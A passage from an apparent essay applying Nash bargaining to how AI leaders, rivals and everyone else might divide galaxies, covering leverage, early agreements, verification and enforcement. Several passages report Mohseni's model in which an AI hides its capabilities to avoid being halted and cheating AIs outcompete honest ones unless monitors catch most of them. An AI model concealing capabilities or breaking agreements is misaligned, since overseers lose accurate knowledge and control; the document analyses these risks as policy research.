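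Suppose one side would win a conflict with 80% probability, the winner would take everything, and conflict would destroy a tenth of the resources. Without a deal, the stronger side can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the total, and the weaker side 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If both have linear preferences and the stronger side receives *x*, the product of their gains from a deal is (*x* − 0.72)(0.82 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 0.77, so the stronger side gets 15.4 billion galaxies and the weaker side gets 4.6 billion. They split the tenth saved by not fighting equally and divide the rest according to their odds of winning. Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that such bargains conflict with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but sees no way to avoid this.

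The weaker side gets a larger share of the deal if conflict would be more destructive. If fighting destroyed half of the resources, its share would rise from 23% to 35%. This gives the weaker side a dangerous reason to threaten more destruction.

Although a war on Earth wouldn't damage distant galaxies, it might kill everyone or lead one side to release an AI it couldn't control. For a side with linear preferences, a 10% chance that nobody ever uses the galaxies is as bad as losing a tenth of them for certain.

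The result is very different if the stronger side is satiable. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and the satiable side's satisfaction from *g* galaxies is *g*/(*g* + 1), as in the earlier examples. An 80% chance of winning 900 galaxies gives it an average satisfaction of 79.9%, about what it would get from four galaxies for certain. Nash's solution gives it 63 galaxies, for a satisfaction of 98.4%, and leaves 937 for a linear rival. The table shows the other combinations, with the same odds and losses from conflict.

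| Stronger side | Weaker side | Galaxies to stronger side | Galaxies to weaker side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Linear | 770 | 230 |
| Satiable | Linear | 63 | 937 |
| Linear | Satiable | 982 | 18 |
| Satiable | Satiable | 667 | 333 |

A satiable controller would therefore be very good for everyone else. But a ruler who wants to own more than anyone else won't be content with 63 galaxies when a rival has 937. A few people with linear preferences could also push a whole government or company to demand more.

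Differences in taste can help even when neither side is easily satisfied. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk with the same 80% and 20% odds, people who want to preserve wild ecosystems bargain with a weaker group that wants to end the suffering of wild animals. The preservationists care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the other group can concentrate on the animals that the preservationists would miss least. Nash's solution gives the preservationists about 88% of the value of complete victory and the other group about 34%, so both do better than they could expect from a conflict, even one that destroyed nothing.

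Sometimes no division is acceptable to both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable. If both sides value resources this way, the stronger side would fight unless it got at least 80.5% of them, and the weaker side would fight unless it got at least 40%. They could avoid the damage by drawing lots with the same odds as the fight, but the loser would have to accept the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such preferences are rare.

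Overconfidence is probably a more common obstacle. If two equally strong sides each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each will demand at least 54%, and no division can satisfy both.

### What everyone else could bargain for

Most people would have no AI army. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humanity and AI, and notes that if AI remains a tool, the same model describes everyone else's bargain with the people who control it. If the controllers don't care about other people, they will share only if they need something the others supply or if the others can hurt them.

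Suppose the controllers would lose 3% of their output without other people's help and another 2% in a conflict. They would then give up at most 5%. Once machines did all the work and nobody could harm the controllers, they would give up nothing. Other people could even end up poorer than before AI, since the controllers could outbid them for land and energy.

Even a little leverage could secure a great deal in space. If the controllers had a 99.9% chance of winning a conflict and would lose only 0.1% of the resources in it, Nash's solution would still give everyone else about 30 million galaxies. That is roughly 360 million stars per person, though only 0.15% of an equal share.

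Only some people would have this leverage, though. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the controllers need, competition between them drives the price down until none of them gains anything. A group does better if it supplies something the controllers can't get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *How to make the future better* suggests that democracies outside the United States could expand their role in the chip supply chain. But the Dutch could use this leverage to demand galaxies for themselves without demanding any for Nigerians.

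A leader might also be able to keep rivals out of space. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates that taking the best orbits and lunar sites would add only $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar space programme. Interceptors that destroyed rockets during launch would be a much greater threat. A system to attempt this would cost between $600 billion and $1.6 trillion over 20 years, which is at most about 0.25% of American output. If it worked, other countries would have little to bargain with except the threat of retaliation on Earth.

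### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

If two governments don't know which will take the lead, they have equal disagreement points. Each can expect half of the nine tenths that would survive a conflict, or 0.45, so Nash's solution gives each half. Two linear governments gain 0.05 each by agreeing. Two satiable governments gain far more. In the example with 1,000 galaxies, agreeing raises each one's satisfaction from an average of about 50% to 99.8%.

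*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could bind themselves to share in this way because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one of them has developed superintelligence, it will no longer have a reason to share. The same argument applies within a country. Almost all Americans might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government, but as some of them realise they could belong to such a group, they will become less willing to agree.

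Uncertainty about who will control AI encourages equal terms only among those who might control it. Nobody expects Tuvalu to build the first superintelligence, so the United States and China could agree to take half of all cosmic resources each and leave nothing for Tuvalu. A fairer early agreement would probably need pressure from ordinary Americans and Chinese people, most of whom don't expect to be among the few who control AI.

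An early deal also has to survive changes in power. Suppose two equal governments agree to take half each, but both expect that in five years one of them will have an 80% chance of winning a conflict. At that point, the stronger government could demand new terms, and the other would have to settle for 23%. The government that expects to weaken could expect 45% if it attacked now, so it would prefer to attack, although both would be better off if they could rely on the original deal.

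Mohseni finds the same problem between humans and increasingly powerful AI. Because humans can't trust the AI to keep its promises, they may halt a transition that could have benefited both sides. A binding promise would solve the problem, but the weaker side needs to obtain it early, because the terms of a later promise will reflect the stronger side's new power.

### Why an expected division encourages people to seize power

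*AI 2040* raises the concern that sides might compete for power before a division, and the linear example shows how strong the incentive could be. If *p* is a side's probability of winning, its share is 0.9*p* + 0.05. A side that raised its probability from 50% to 80% before the division would gain 5.4 billion galaxies.

One side might get ahead by skipping safety tests. If the odds are even and its preferences are linear, it would accept up to a 1.8% chance of destroying everything to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Its rival has the same incentive. If both take the risk, their odds return to 50% and they face a 3.5% chance of catastrophe.

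Fixed shares would remove this incentive, provided everyone believed the division would last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. They deploy it too early if the winner takes almost everything, because they fear coming second. Sharing the gains equally removes that pressure, so they can weigh the benefits of deployment against the danger of misalignment.

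*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause on superintelligence is also more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible helps too. Once both countries are sure it is possible, the one behind may become desperate and the one ahead overconfident. Rapid progress in AI is removing that uncertainty, which makes it more important to reduce the winner's advantage.

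### What could make a promise last

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) considers a hypothetical promise by China to let Western countries develop their own advanced AI even if China develops it first. It concludes that those countries would need very robust technical and institutional safeguards before they could rely on the promise. A company's promise isn't enough either, as OpenAI showed when it abandoned its profit cap.

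One safeguard is to distribute control of AI, so that nobody can break the deal alone. In *AI 2040*, companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries deter one another from cheating by threatening each other's AI hardware. Distributing control in this way would keep the disagreement points close together. But it would also give more people access to dangerous technology, and a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that nobody could make the published research secret again. Threatening to destroy chips on Earth would also not stop probes that had already left.

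Verification can reduce the reward for cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses safeguards built into AI chips and which kind of agreement would least improve the chance of winning for the first country to break it. Suppose a deal gives each side half the resources, and a renewed race would destroy a tenth of them. A side with linear preferences gains by breaking the deal only if its head start gives it more than a 56% chance of winning. If the race also carries a 20% chance of total catastrophe, it needs more than a 69% chance. A satiable side wouldn't break the deal even for a 99% chance. Inspectors therefore need to catch each violation before the cheater gets far ahead, but not necessarily at once.

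They should also avoid punishing a country just for having more capable AI. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any highly capable AI, even a well-intentioned one may have a reason to hide what it can do. A government or company could likewise hide how capable its AI is to avoid being punished for it.

Developers could also build AIs that uphold the deal. Such an AI would refuse to help Lermen's chief executive defy the board, or to send probes to someone else's galaxies. A published specification is a start, but the company that wrote it could change it. It would be safer to require several governments to approve any change, and to let each of them check that the AIs follow the specification.

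*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) argues that AI designed for joint ownership could make powerful rivals more likely to share than to race. But the paper also shows that when the owners disagree about facts, an AI that makes the best use of both owners' beliefs will gradually give more weight to the owner whose predictions come true. Suppose two governments begin with equal weight, and ten events occur that the first thought 60% likely and the second 40%. The first government would end up with about 58 times as much weight as the second. Both might agree to this in advance, since each expects to be right, but it could turn an equal division into a very unequal one. The governments should therefore fix their shares of the galaxies and let the AI bet with only a small part of them.

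AIs that honor the deal may also be outcompeted by AIs that don't. In Mohseni's model, AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If honest AIs leave 90% of resources to humans and cheats leave nothing, the cheats will spread faster unless monitors catch more than 90% of them, even if those caught lose everything. This applies to any AI guardians on space probes too. Anyone relying on the guardians has to trust them, so the problem of aligning AI remains.

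Distance makes it especially important to agree on terms before launch. In an essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, would need about 110 million years to collect representatives from the edge and send back its decisions. It suggests that rivals could either divide the universe into regions or give every probe the same agreed mixture of their values. With a mixture, nobody could cheat by settling more than their share, and each settlement might contain enough people from every side to stop any one side from taking over. However, the probes' goals would have to remain stable for billions of years.

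Finally, a deal will last longer if the public thinks it is fair. Officials and engineers are more likely to expose cheating, or refuse to take part in it, if they believe in the rule. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion wanted any plan to fit into one paragraph that a fairly smart person would recognise as reasonable. "Everyone gets the same amount" passes this test easily. But public support isn't enough by itself. The countries able to mine the deep seabed, for example, got the treaty governing it changed. Public support will probably have the most influence while AI companies and governments still need people's cooperation, so people should use it to secure the other safeguards first.

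### Who could block each rule

The table compares the five rules. The galaxy counts for the leader and its rival assume that both have linear preferences and that their odds are still 80% and 20%.

| Rule | Who could block it | What they would lose by accepting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal per-capita shares | The leading AI power | If it were the United States, 95% of the 15.4 billion galaxies it could bargain for |
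| Snapshot shares | The leading AI power, or companies that plan to create digital minds | The same for the leader, and claims for any minds created after the date |
| First possession | A rival that could attack data centres or launch sites | Up to 4.6 billion galaxies that it could have won by bargaining |
| Contribution to building AI | Governments, or executives whom the AI obeys | Governments lose control of space to shareholders, and executives have to share with other investors |
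| Windfall pledges | The companies that made them | What they promised, or up to 9.4 billion galaxies under the adapted Windfall Clause |

Under first possession, a rival that expects to get nothing would rather fight for an 18% expected share. It would accept the rule only if it thought it had almost no chance of winning the fight. Claims based on contribution need governments to enforce them, and China's government has little reason to protect American shareholders' claims to most of the universe.

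Windfall pledges are easy for companies to accept early, but the same companies could block them later by refusing to pay.

The leader would give up the most under equal shares. The snapshot version also affects countries with growing populations, but few of them could block a launch. If Americans obtained 15.4 billion galaxies through bargaining and shared them equally, each would have about 45, compared with 2.4 under an equal worldwide division. A linear leader would refuse the worldwide division because it could expect 14.4 billion galaxies from a conflict. It would leave at most 5.6 billion for everyone else, or about 0.7 of a galaxy each if divided equally. To get more from a linear leader, other people would have to secure a binding agreement before it took the lead or reduce what it could gain by fighting.
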